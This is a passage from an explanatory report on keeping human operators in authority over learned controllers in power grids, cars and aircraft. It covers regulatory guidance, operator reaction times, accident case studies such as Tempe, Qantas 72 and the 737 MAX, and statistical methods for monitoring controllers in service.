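Engineers avoid this by having the standby controller track the station's actual output. Just before the transfer, it sets I to 80 − 5 = 75 MW, so its own output starts at 80 MW and changes gradually from there. In a transfer to manual control, the operator's setting should likewise start at the present value. But if the present output is dangerous, for example because 80 MW is overloading a line, a smooth start prolongs the danger, and the standby controller should instead reduce the output as quickly as the station allows.

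**A safe default.** In the battery example, the line will disconnect if the system waits for approval and the operator never answers. Waiting is therefore not always safe, and the designers could have a conventional automatic scheme reduce the line's load after nine minutes without an answer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, contains a similar default. The car signals the driver to take over, normally waits at least ten seconds, and then brings itself to a stop if the driver still hasn't responded.

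The learned controller can also fail to respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They also advise owners to make sure every process that uses AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system to existing emergency procedures. Owners have to maintain the conventional system for this to work, which reduces the savings they can expect from a learned one.

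Retraining produces a different network, so the operator has to approve the controller again. The plant's computer can enforce this by running only files whose digital fingerprint matches an approved version. It should also keep the previous version, in case the new one does worse.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously refining AI models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment. Operators can do both only if testing keeps pace with retraining. If a full set of tests takes a month, weekly retraining produces versions faster than anyone can test and approve them.

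### What energy bodies ask for

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, says the operator should have the final input on AI-generated actions. Controllers that only advise, or that need approval before acting, clearly meet this condition, and controllers that act without a human don't. The case is less clear when a controller acts unless the operator vetoes it, since an operator who had three minutes to refuse has arguably had the final input, even if they weren't watching the screen.

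The white paper isn't a standard, so utilities don't have to follow it. NERC's binding standards do require certified people in real-time operating positions, whatever software they use. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes newer, voluntary NERC guidance from May 2026 on the sudden changes in demand that data centres and other large consumers can cause. That guidance doesn't cover AI that controls the grid.

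In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and the time an AI system may take to respond. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

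The guidance still allows automatic control, such as local controllers that run small trained models to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. These may act too quickly for a person to approve each command. The guidance also recommends giving the AI system its own identity in the records, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators might be unable to tell whether an operator or the learned controller opened a line. All of these measures are voluntary.

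Ofgem presents its guidance, updated in May 2026, as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. Energy companies' existing licence conditions remain binding. Ofgem recommends human oversight from the earliest stage, but it doesn't ask for a person to approve every action. Its examples include software that controls battery storage and software that dispatches energy to keep the system stable. For such uses, it suggests setting guardrails that keep the system in a safe state and training operators to recognise a malfunction and intervene.

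Ofgem prefers to regulate outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality in a rapidly changing technology. But two companies could then give their operators very different powers and both claim to follow the guidance. Ofgem also warns that a malfunction in an opaque system may look like normal operation unless someone checks the system separately. An operator with a working override could then see no reason to use it.

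Companies that have discussed their plans with Ofgem generally favour human control. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) reports that participants in one workshop stressed human oversight, audit trails and "kill-switches". On a power grid, a kill switch is only useful if another controller or a person can take over immediately. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that another group agreed in July 2026 that AI should support decisions and not make them. But that group was discussing investment decisions, which people usually have plenty of time to make, and its conclusions are not Ofgem's policy.

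### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will legally require human oversight of some controllers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to be safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

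It isn't obvious which grid controllers this definition covers. It clearly covers software that detects a dangerous overload and disconnects the line, and probably doesn't cover software that forecasts prices for traders. A controller that sets the output of power stations is harder to classify. It seems to fit the definition because its failure could endanger people. However, an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A controller that runs the grid is clearly necessary, so a literal reading could exempt it but not its alarm system. That would be a strange result, and owners would be unwise to rely on it.

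The Act also exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. Developers might seek this exemption for an advisory tool such as GridOptions, but their argument would be weak if operators almost always followed the tool's plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a comprehensive risk assessment as the first step to finding out which of the Act's requirements apply to the tool.

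Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

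The oversight measures required by Article 14 depend on the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The article therefore doesn't require approval before each action, and a controller that acts immediately could comply if operators can override it. A controller that acts when humans have no way to intervene would be much harder to defend. Because the controller must be able to stop in a safe state, an off switch alone isn't enough if it is keeping a grid stable.

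Providers of these infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body, but they have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe its retraining in advance and avoid a new legal assessment each time. A grid operator that wants to test every new version should require such testing in its contract.

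These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in already regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system on the market or in service before the duties apply generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

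The Act mostly leaves vehicles, trains and aircraft to the laws of their own sectors, because authorities already approve these products before use and lawmakers wanted to avoid an overlapping procedure. Almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly to products under those laws, but the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new sector rules on AI safety components.

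The high-risk list covers the management of road traffic, including learned controllers for traffic lights, but not of rail or air traffic. Electricity is therefore the only one of the three kinds of network studied by AI4REALNET that is on the list. A train dispatcher and a grid operator could use very similar software, but only the grid operator's would be listed as high-risk.

### The aviation agency's levels

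The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scale than AI4REALNET. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides AI systems into three levels, each with two parts. The examples here apply these levels to air traffic control.

- **Level 1, assistance.** At 1A the software improves what the controller perceives, for example by highlighting two aircraft on converging paths. At 1B it also helps with the decision, for example by proposing a turn.
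- **Level 2, human–AI teaming.** At 2A, called cooperation, the software carries out tasks under an agreed division of work and reports back. It might send routine instructions to aircraft that the controller has assigned to it. At 2B, called collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can divide the work differently as the situation changes.
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** At 3A the software decides and acts, and a person can override it but mainly steps in when alerted. At 3B nobody can override it.

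AI4REALNET's middle mode is closest to 2B, since both depend on the person and the software keeping each other informed. Unusually, EASA has a separate level for decisions that people can't override. One use it foresees is keeping an aircraft safe after human oversight is lost, for example because the pilot is unconscious.

The teaming levels describe how people and software share work, but they don't specify what happens when a person doesn't respond. Software at level 2A could wait for approval before sending each instruction, or send it unless the human controller objected within ten seconds. A developer who claims level 2A should therefore have to state what the software does by default.

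In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering levels 1 and 2. Like the concept paper, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which software learns from a fixed set of data. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it offers little guidance to a developer whose air traffic advisory software learned by trial and error in a simulator.

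## Can operators use their authority in time?

An override helps only if the operator can notice a problem, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out before the system breaches its safety envelope. Some events leave hours for this, while others end before an operator can notice them.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Frequency can leave its limits faster than any person can react. When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency f at first changes at a rate of

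df/dt = −f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, S is the capacity of the generators still running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply that capacity. Suppose H is 4 seconds and a small island grid loses power equal to 10% of S. Frequency then falls by 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it drops from 50 Hz to 49 Hz, where automatic load-shedding begins in continental Europe, in 1.6 seconds. On a grid ten times as large, the same loss would take 16 seconds to do this. Reserves and load-shedding therefore have to respond without waiting for an operator.

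Operators usually have minutes to respond to an overloaded line. The time available for railway and air traffic decisions varies more, according to Mussi and colleagues. After an accident, train dispatchers may have to decide within minutes, but they can have a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can plan one or two hours ahead for a military exercise that closes some airspace, but they have only minutes if a controller falls ill.

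Grid operators may know about tomorrow's congestion many hours in advance, but some remedies are slow. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* points out that switching a line is quick, while starting a power station can take a few hours. Operators may therefore have to decide hours before the overload.

### How long people need

Researchers have measured many driver takeovers, mostly in simulators. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. That is too slow for the earlier example of a car travelling at 20 m/s, 43 metres behind another that brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the rear car can brake just as hard, its driver has to start braking within 2.2 seconds to avoid a collision. A driver who starts after 2.7 seconds hits the stationary car at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

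The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. Some drivers could probably have responded faster under time pressure, but designers of a system that allows ten seconds can't assume that everyone will be ready.

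*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an operator in a grid control room should ideally have 35 minutes to study a problem and make an informed decision. This figure was chosen for a competition, not measured. In the same competition, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so if 35 minutes is realistic, a warning would have to come about 20 minutes before the overload starts.

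### Loss of attention and skill

Reaction time estimates apply only when the person is paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, or to take a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong. In a related problem, automation complacency, people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

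Suppose a learned controller makes one bad recommendation in 10,000, and an operator reviews 50 each shift. The operator will see a bad one about every 200 shifts, or once a working year. Checking the other 9,999 brings no visible benefit, so the checks understandably become superficial. Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision-support systems often add to this monotonous monitoring.

Operators can also lose the skill they need to take over. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* names over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. It notes that an operator can need months of training to learn a different grid, so nobody can regain lost knowledge during an emergency. It recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. However, both this paper and the one by Mussi and colleagues argue from general research on people and automation,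 and neither measures skill loss among operators.

Studies in other jobs have measured how well people work when automation is reduced or absent. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

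These results suggest that judgement may fade before manual skill does. That would be a serious problem for a grid operator, whose job is mostly judgement.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact:

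- **About 6 seconds:** The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show.
- **5.6 seconds:** The car detects the pedestrian. Its software classifies her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discards her previous positions, so it never correctly predicts her path.
- **3.9 seconds:** The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now be likely to see her.
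- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognises an emergency. It holds back braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator.
- **About 1 second:** The operator looks up.
- **0.2 seconds:** The delay ends. Because full braking can no longer prevent the crash, the software is designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator begins to steer.

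According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and avoid the crash, but she would have had to spot the pedestrian herself. An alert from the software as soon as it recognised the emergency would have given her only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the driving studies.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The car's camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed such videos. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which probably made the task feel safer than it was.

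Uber had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It phased out the delay in its own emergency braking and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. Except for the camera system, these measures make the car less dependent on one person's attention, which seems wise given how poor people are at monitoring.

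### Alarms with a limited budget

If people can't watch continuously, software can call them when it needs help, but people learn to ignore alarms that come too often. Marot and colleagues built this problem into the 2021 edition of the grid-operation competition, which had 24 test weeks. Each learned or rule-based controller could warn a simulated operator when it predicted that it would fail, but every alarm used one unit of an "attention budget". The budget held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day. A controller that had used up its budget could not send another alarm until the budget recovered.

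An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid collapsed, and it scored highest at 35 minutes. It also had to name one of three regions, and it lost a third of its score if the region was wrong. A collapse without a valid alarm subtracted 200 points, and a week without a collapse added 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total.

The winning controller and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. But the individual scores imply that only one of these nine warnings named the right region, when guessing would have got about three right. An operator who trusted the other eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

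The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the simulated days it survived. Only five were valid warnings of a collapse, so an operator would have been called about 16 times for each one. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, because the controller may have found a solution after raising them. In the winner's three other failures, its best alarm came 10 minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. Such late alarms often followed the sudden loss of an important line.

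Marot and colleagues then tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded. Paired with a controller that did nothing, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long runs. Paired with a controller that simulated and chose corrective actions, it did so in 10. When the rule also simulated the loss of further lines, the totals rose to 21 and 13. The more capable controller solves the problems that are easy to predict, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Better controllers may therefore be worse at warning people, who are also less alert because the controller rarely fails.

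The budget is a reasonable way to make software raise alarms sparingly, but no human operators took part in the competition, so it can't show whether people would respond well to about four alarms a week.

### Fewer options and earlier handover

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* proposes replacing dozens of screens with a single interface that lists only the most important tasks, with information and recommendations for each. This gives operators less to monitor, but they may miss a problem that the software leaves off the list, so they still need a view of the grid that doesn't depend on the software's ranking.

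Showing a few options can also influence the operator's judgement. People tend to rely too much on the first information they see (anchoring) and to look for evidence that confirms it. Mussi and colleagues suggest that the software could instead provide evidence for and against the operator's own hypothesis. For example, an operator might propose moving generation to relieve a line, and the software would show which failures the plan would and would not survive. The operator has to think before seeing an answer, which should also help preserve skill. This takes time, so it suits day-ahead congestion better than a line that will disconnect in 15 minutes.

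Early handover gives operators more time, but it relies on prediction. To give an operator 35 minutes when a line can remain overloaded for only 15, the software has to raise the alarm 20 minutes before the overload begins. Forecasts are less certain further ahead, so earlier alarms will more often take up operators' attention unnecessarily.

The Tempe car handled one kind of handover well. If it was about to leave its mapped route, it alerted the operator in advance, and if the operator didn't respond, it sounded another alert and began to slow down. This works for a map boundary, whose location is known in advance, but a pedestrian in the road gives no such notice, and there Uber relied on the operator to respond without an alert.

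### Hard and soft flight limits

In an emergency that leaves only seconds to respond, an automatic system may act against the operator's command. The longest experience with such systems comes from airliners. The systems described below raise the same question of authority, although none of them is a learned controller.

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal mode, the computers enforce some hard limits, so the aircraft won't bank beyond 67° or exceed its permitted load factor however far the pilot moves the sidestick. After certain failures, the computers switch to an "alternate" mode with fewer protections. After more failures, they switch to a "direct" mode with no protections, in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's commands.

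Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. This lets the pilot exceed the limit after deciding that an emergency justifies the risk, whereas a hard limit lets a frightened pilot pull as hard as possible without overstressing the aircraft.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. Two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why. The computers compared three measurements of the angle at which the wing met the air. If one of the two they normally used differed sharply from the others, they relied on a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every fault, but a false spike 1.2 seconds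 after another could get through. When one did, the computers acted as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the ATSB found that the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds and descended about 150 feet in that time. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the computers pitched the nose down again, and the captain's sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The crew then had to fly to the nearest suitable airport while false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding.

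This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and the closely related A340. The ATSB also considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Airbus redesigned its method for comparing the readings.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) classes MCAS as stability augmentation, intended to improve handling. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes MCAS as vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the difference was about 59°. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346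 people.

The pilots formally had full authority, since they could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few. A battery that executes whichever command arrived last has the same fault, because an automatic command can override the operator's earlier one.

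A second pair of switches could have disabled MCAS for good. A different crew had used them to survive the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also appear to have used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance, and keeping the nose up took constant force. The flight data suggest that the switches were later back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

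Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this assumption helped keep the failure in a less severe safety category. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", CBS News reported, citing the House investigation.

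The NTSB also found that Boeing's safety tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one in the tests. A grid operator testing how quickly its staff can take over from a learned controller after a fault should include all the alarms that fault would set off.

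### Dividing authority

Supporters of hard limits can point out that the A330's flaw appeared once in 28 million flight hours, and that pilots make dangerous inputs too. Automatic ground-collision avoidance has also saved pilots who were unconscious. Those who would let the human override the limits reply that a limit is only as reliable as its sensors, and that designers can't foresee every fault. On Flight 72, the computers were wrong, and the captain's correct inputs had no effect for two seconds.

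The severity of an accident depends less on whether a system's limits are hard or soft than on how long the system can keep acting on an error and whether one human action can stop it. Everyone survived Flight 72, even though the pilot had no override for two seconds, while the 737 MAX crews crashed despite having an override they could use at any time.

One compromise is to give automation priority when its sensors agree and a person has too little time to act, and to give the person priority otherwise. This rule works for Tempe, where 1.2 seconds was too short for the operator but the car's sensors were still tracking an object ahead. It also works for the 737 MAX, where the sensors disagreed and the crews had minutes to act. On Flight 72, it would have kept the computers from pushing the nose down only if they had recognised the false reading, and they had failed to do so even though they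 compared three sensors.

An Air France accident in June 2009 is the hardest case for this compromise. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers switched to the alternate mode, which doesn't prevent a stall. The crew had a little over four minutes, but one pilot kept the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The rule gave authority to the pilots, who had time to act but did not understand the situation. The rule therefore depends on training operators for the moments when automation hands over control.

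Limiting what an automatic controller can do when it overrides the operator also helps. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per event and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column. On a grid, a small, reversible automatic action can still give the operator more time to decide.

In the earlier thermal example, a line overheats about 8 minutes after its load jumps to 120% of its rating. If a battery brings the load down to 105% within a minute, the line takes about 17 minutes to overheat. A power station that needs 15 minutes to change its output can then help if the operator decides within about two minutes of the original jump. If the battery can bring the load down to 100%, the operator has until the battery runs out.

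## How is a controller checked against its envelope once it is in service?

A controller that passed every test before release can still leave its envelope years later because the plant, the sensors or the traffic around it have changed, so checks continue in service. Software compares the current state with the envelope within seconds or minutes. Engineers look for trends in margins, interventions and overrides over weeks. The controller also needs new tests and a new approval whenever someone changes the model, the plant or the envelope.

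### The assessment cycle in a control room

To check N−1 security on live data, control rooms use real-time contingency analysis, which runs as a cycle:

1. Sensors report flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds.
2. These readings never agree exactly. For example, meters may show 200 MW entering a substation and 196 MW leaving it. A program called a state estimator calculates the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings.
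3. A second program removes each listed line, transformer or generator from this model in turn and calculates whether the rest would stay within limits.
4. Operators judge the results and act on any violation, and the cycle starts again.

ERCOT in Texas uses the second step to find limits the grid already exceeds and the third to find limits it would exceed after a failure, according to NERC's *2022 MSA Conference Session 2* (2022). A separate tool monitors the grid's stability limits.

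NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a binding standard in North America, requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, compared with every 15 minutes in Europe. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in practice, operators run one every five minutes. If the software fails to find a solution, staff then have time to repair the model before the deadline. Some control rooms run the steps at different rates. Under ISO New England's *Contingency Analysis* (2024), the software updates its estimate of the grid in every automatic run but simulates failures only in every second one.

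ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the assessment as a human judgement on the tools' output, so the calculation is only part of it. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC's standards.

A learned controller that adjusts a battery every five seconds makes 60 decisions between two five-minute assessments, so these assessments can't replace a safety filter. They can, however, catch a series of individually permitted actions that together leave the grid unable to survive a failure. For this to work, the simulation should include the controller's own response. If the controller would react to a lost line by discharging the battery into another line that is already overloaded, a simulation that holds the battery's output constant will be too optimistic.

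The cycle also depends on fresh data. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC reviewed how control rooms assess the grid after losing data or tools. ReliabilityFirst's slides on that review, *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021), advise companies to define when to switch to an alternative assessment, for example after 10 or 15 minutes. A learned controller that relies on the same data should lose its authority no later than that switch.

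### Whether a vehicle is still in its design domain

An automated car can look up some of the conditions of its design domain in advance. Suppose it may drive itself only where the road has a central barrier, and the map shows that the barrier ends ahead. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 300 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs another 150 metres to stop, braking gently at 3 m/s². It therefore has to check the map at least 450 metres ahead.

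Fog comes with less warning, so the car has to keep estimating visibility as it drives. One low reading may only mean that spray has hit the camera, and a car that reacted to every low reading would keep stopping on the motorway for no reason. But if the car waits for five seconds of consistent readings, it travels 150 metres outside its design domain before it responds. Designers have to balance needless stops against late responses, and they can use records from service to check whether they chose the right balance.

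### What to measure

Over weeks, engineers need a few measures that they can compare from one period to the next.

| Measure | What engineers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Distance to the nearest limit | How long the system stayed close to it |
| Exceedances | Number and length of periods beyond a limit | Near misses |
| Intervention rate | Interventions per hour of relevant operation | Dangerous actions that nobody noticed |
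| False alarm rate | Share of safe periods with an alarm | Operators' reactions to the alarms |
| Missed alarm rate | Share of dangerous periods without an alarm | Kinds of danger that have not yet occurred |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the decision to disengage until the system is safe | Slower responses in conditions not yet met |

The last measure can reveal a mistake in the envelope itself. If a filter uses a brake response time of 0.3 seconds but the logged time is 0.5 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs four metres more to stop than the filter allows.

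Rates also need the right denominator. Suppose a filter intervened 20 times in one week with 10 congested hours and 30 times in the next, which had 40. The count rose by half, but the rate per congested hour fell from 2 to 0.75.

### Margin as a single score

Signal temporal logic, a notation for writing requirements on measurements over time, turns a rule into a margin. For the rule "loading always stays below 100%", the score is

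ρ = min (100 − x(t))

where x(t) is the loading at time t, in per cent, and the minimum is over all the readings. Readings of 82, 95 and 91% are 18, 5 and 9 points below the limit, so the score is 5 points. Engineers call this score robustness, because the rule would still hold if every reading were wrong by slightly less than 5 points. A negative score means a breach. If the second reading had been 103%, the score would be −3.

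The notation can also express a permitted overload. Suppose a line whose loading exceeds 100% must return below that limit within 15 minutes, and readings five minutes apart are 104, 102, 98 and 97%. The margins are −4, −2, 2 and 3 points. Because the line only has to be below the limit at some point in the 15 minutes, its score is the best margin, and it passes by 3 points. Under the simpler rule that loading must stay below 100% throughout, the score would be the worst margin, and the line would fail by 4 points.

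When several rules apply together, the lowest score counts, so the scores must use the same units. For example, as a percentage of the limit, a line 5 percentage points below its thermal limit has a margin of 5%, while a voltage 3 kV below a limit of 420 kV has a tighter margin of 0.7%.

If the lowest score each week is falling, for example from 12 to 9, 7 and then 5, engineers can notice the decline before anything breaches a limit. But the score reflects only the worst reading, so a line that reaches 95% once gets the same score of 5 as a line that stays at 95% all day. It also doesn't show what happened between readings.

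### Why few interventions can be a bad sign

Suppose two controllers each propose 10,000 actions. Of the first controller's actions, 10 are dangerous, and its monitor blocks nine of them. Of the second's, 100 are dangerous, and its monitor also blocks nine. Both logs show nine interventions, but one dangerous action gets through in the first case and 91 in the second.

A monitor is especially dangerous when it stops without anyone knowing. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed. The utility's operators didn't realise this for more than an hour while lines tripped, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* now requires a separate process that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

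That process wouldn't detect a monitor that uses a wrong model. Engineers can test for this by running the monitor on known dangerous cases and counting how many it flags. They can also compare its log with records from independent equipment, for example to find overloads that a line's own protection recorded but the monitor missed.

A fall in the number of human overrides may mean that the controller has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. Reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations helps to distinguish the two, because reviewers can find bad ones that nobody challenged.

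### Drift and unfamiliar inputs

Drift can come from the plant, such as a battery that loses capacity, or from the inputs, such as a neighbourhood that adds solar panels. One way to detect it is to compare the plant's behaviour with the controller's predictions and add up the differences.

Take the battery with a hidden 4 kW load from the earlier example. Each hour, it loses 4 kWh more than its model predicts. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, updates a running total:

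S_new = max(0, S + error − allowance)

With an allowance of 1 kWh, ordinary errors that average zero usually leave the total near zero. The hidden load raises the total to 3, 6, 9 and then 12 kWh, so an alarm set at 10 kWh goes off in the fourth hour. But in the earlier example, the same load took the battery below its reserve in 54 minutes. Engineers would need a lower alarm level and more frequent comparisons, which would cause more false alarms.

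Out-of-distribution detection instead flags individual inputs that are unlike the training data. In the runway-tracking system that He and Schumann tested, an afternoon image showing the aircraft's shadow would be such an input for a network trained only on morning images. A detector typically scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually overlap, so every threshold produces errors. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 1 wrongly flags 16% of familiar inputs and misses 16% of unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold to about 1.64 cuts false alarms to 5% but increases misses to 36%.

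Even a 5% false alarm rate can be far too high. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the detector catches 64 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 79 is real. These error rates also hold only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers tested. And unfamiliar inputs aren't always the dangerous ones, since a controller may handle an unusual heatwave well and fail on an ordinary day.

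### Why repeated testing misleads

Suppose an engineer tests every morning whether the controller has become worse, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

After 90 days, the chance that a good controller has produced at least one false positive is 99%, so an engineer who withdraws a controller at the first positive result will almost certainly withdraw it by then even if it is good.

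Dividing the 5% among 30 tests keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each test then has to meet a significance level of 0.17%, which makes real problems harder to detect. The engineer also has to know in advance how many tests there will be, which is difficult when a controller may stay in service for years.

### Evidence that accumulates

Anytime-valid monitoring doesn't require the number of tests to be fixed in advance. It works like betting against the claim that the controller is still good. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and a gambler who starts with €1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20. If an engineer raises an alarm at €20, the total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the engineer checks. For a permitted false-alarm probability α, the threshold is 1/α.

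Suppose the claim is that, whatever happened before, the filter has at most a 10% chance of intervening on any given day. The evidence score starts at 1. The engineer multiplies it by 2.8 on each day with an intervention and by 0.8 on each day without one. At exactly 10%, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If interventions occur on days 2, 5 and 7, the score is 7.2 after eight days. A fourth intervention on day 9 raises it to 20.1, and the alarm goes off. Isolated interventions have little lasting effect, because the quiet days after them wear the score down.

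*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a controller's safety certificate. The certificate is a function B of the system's state and, unlike the earlier barrier function, is low where the system is safe. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. If B starts at 0.02, then by the gambler's argument the system has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

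When developers learn B from data, it may break the third condition in places the data didn't cover. The monitor therefore multiplies its evidence score at each step by

1 + λ·(B_next − B_now)

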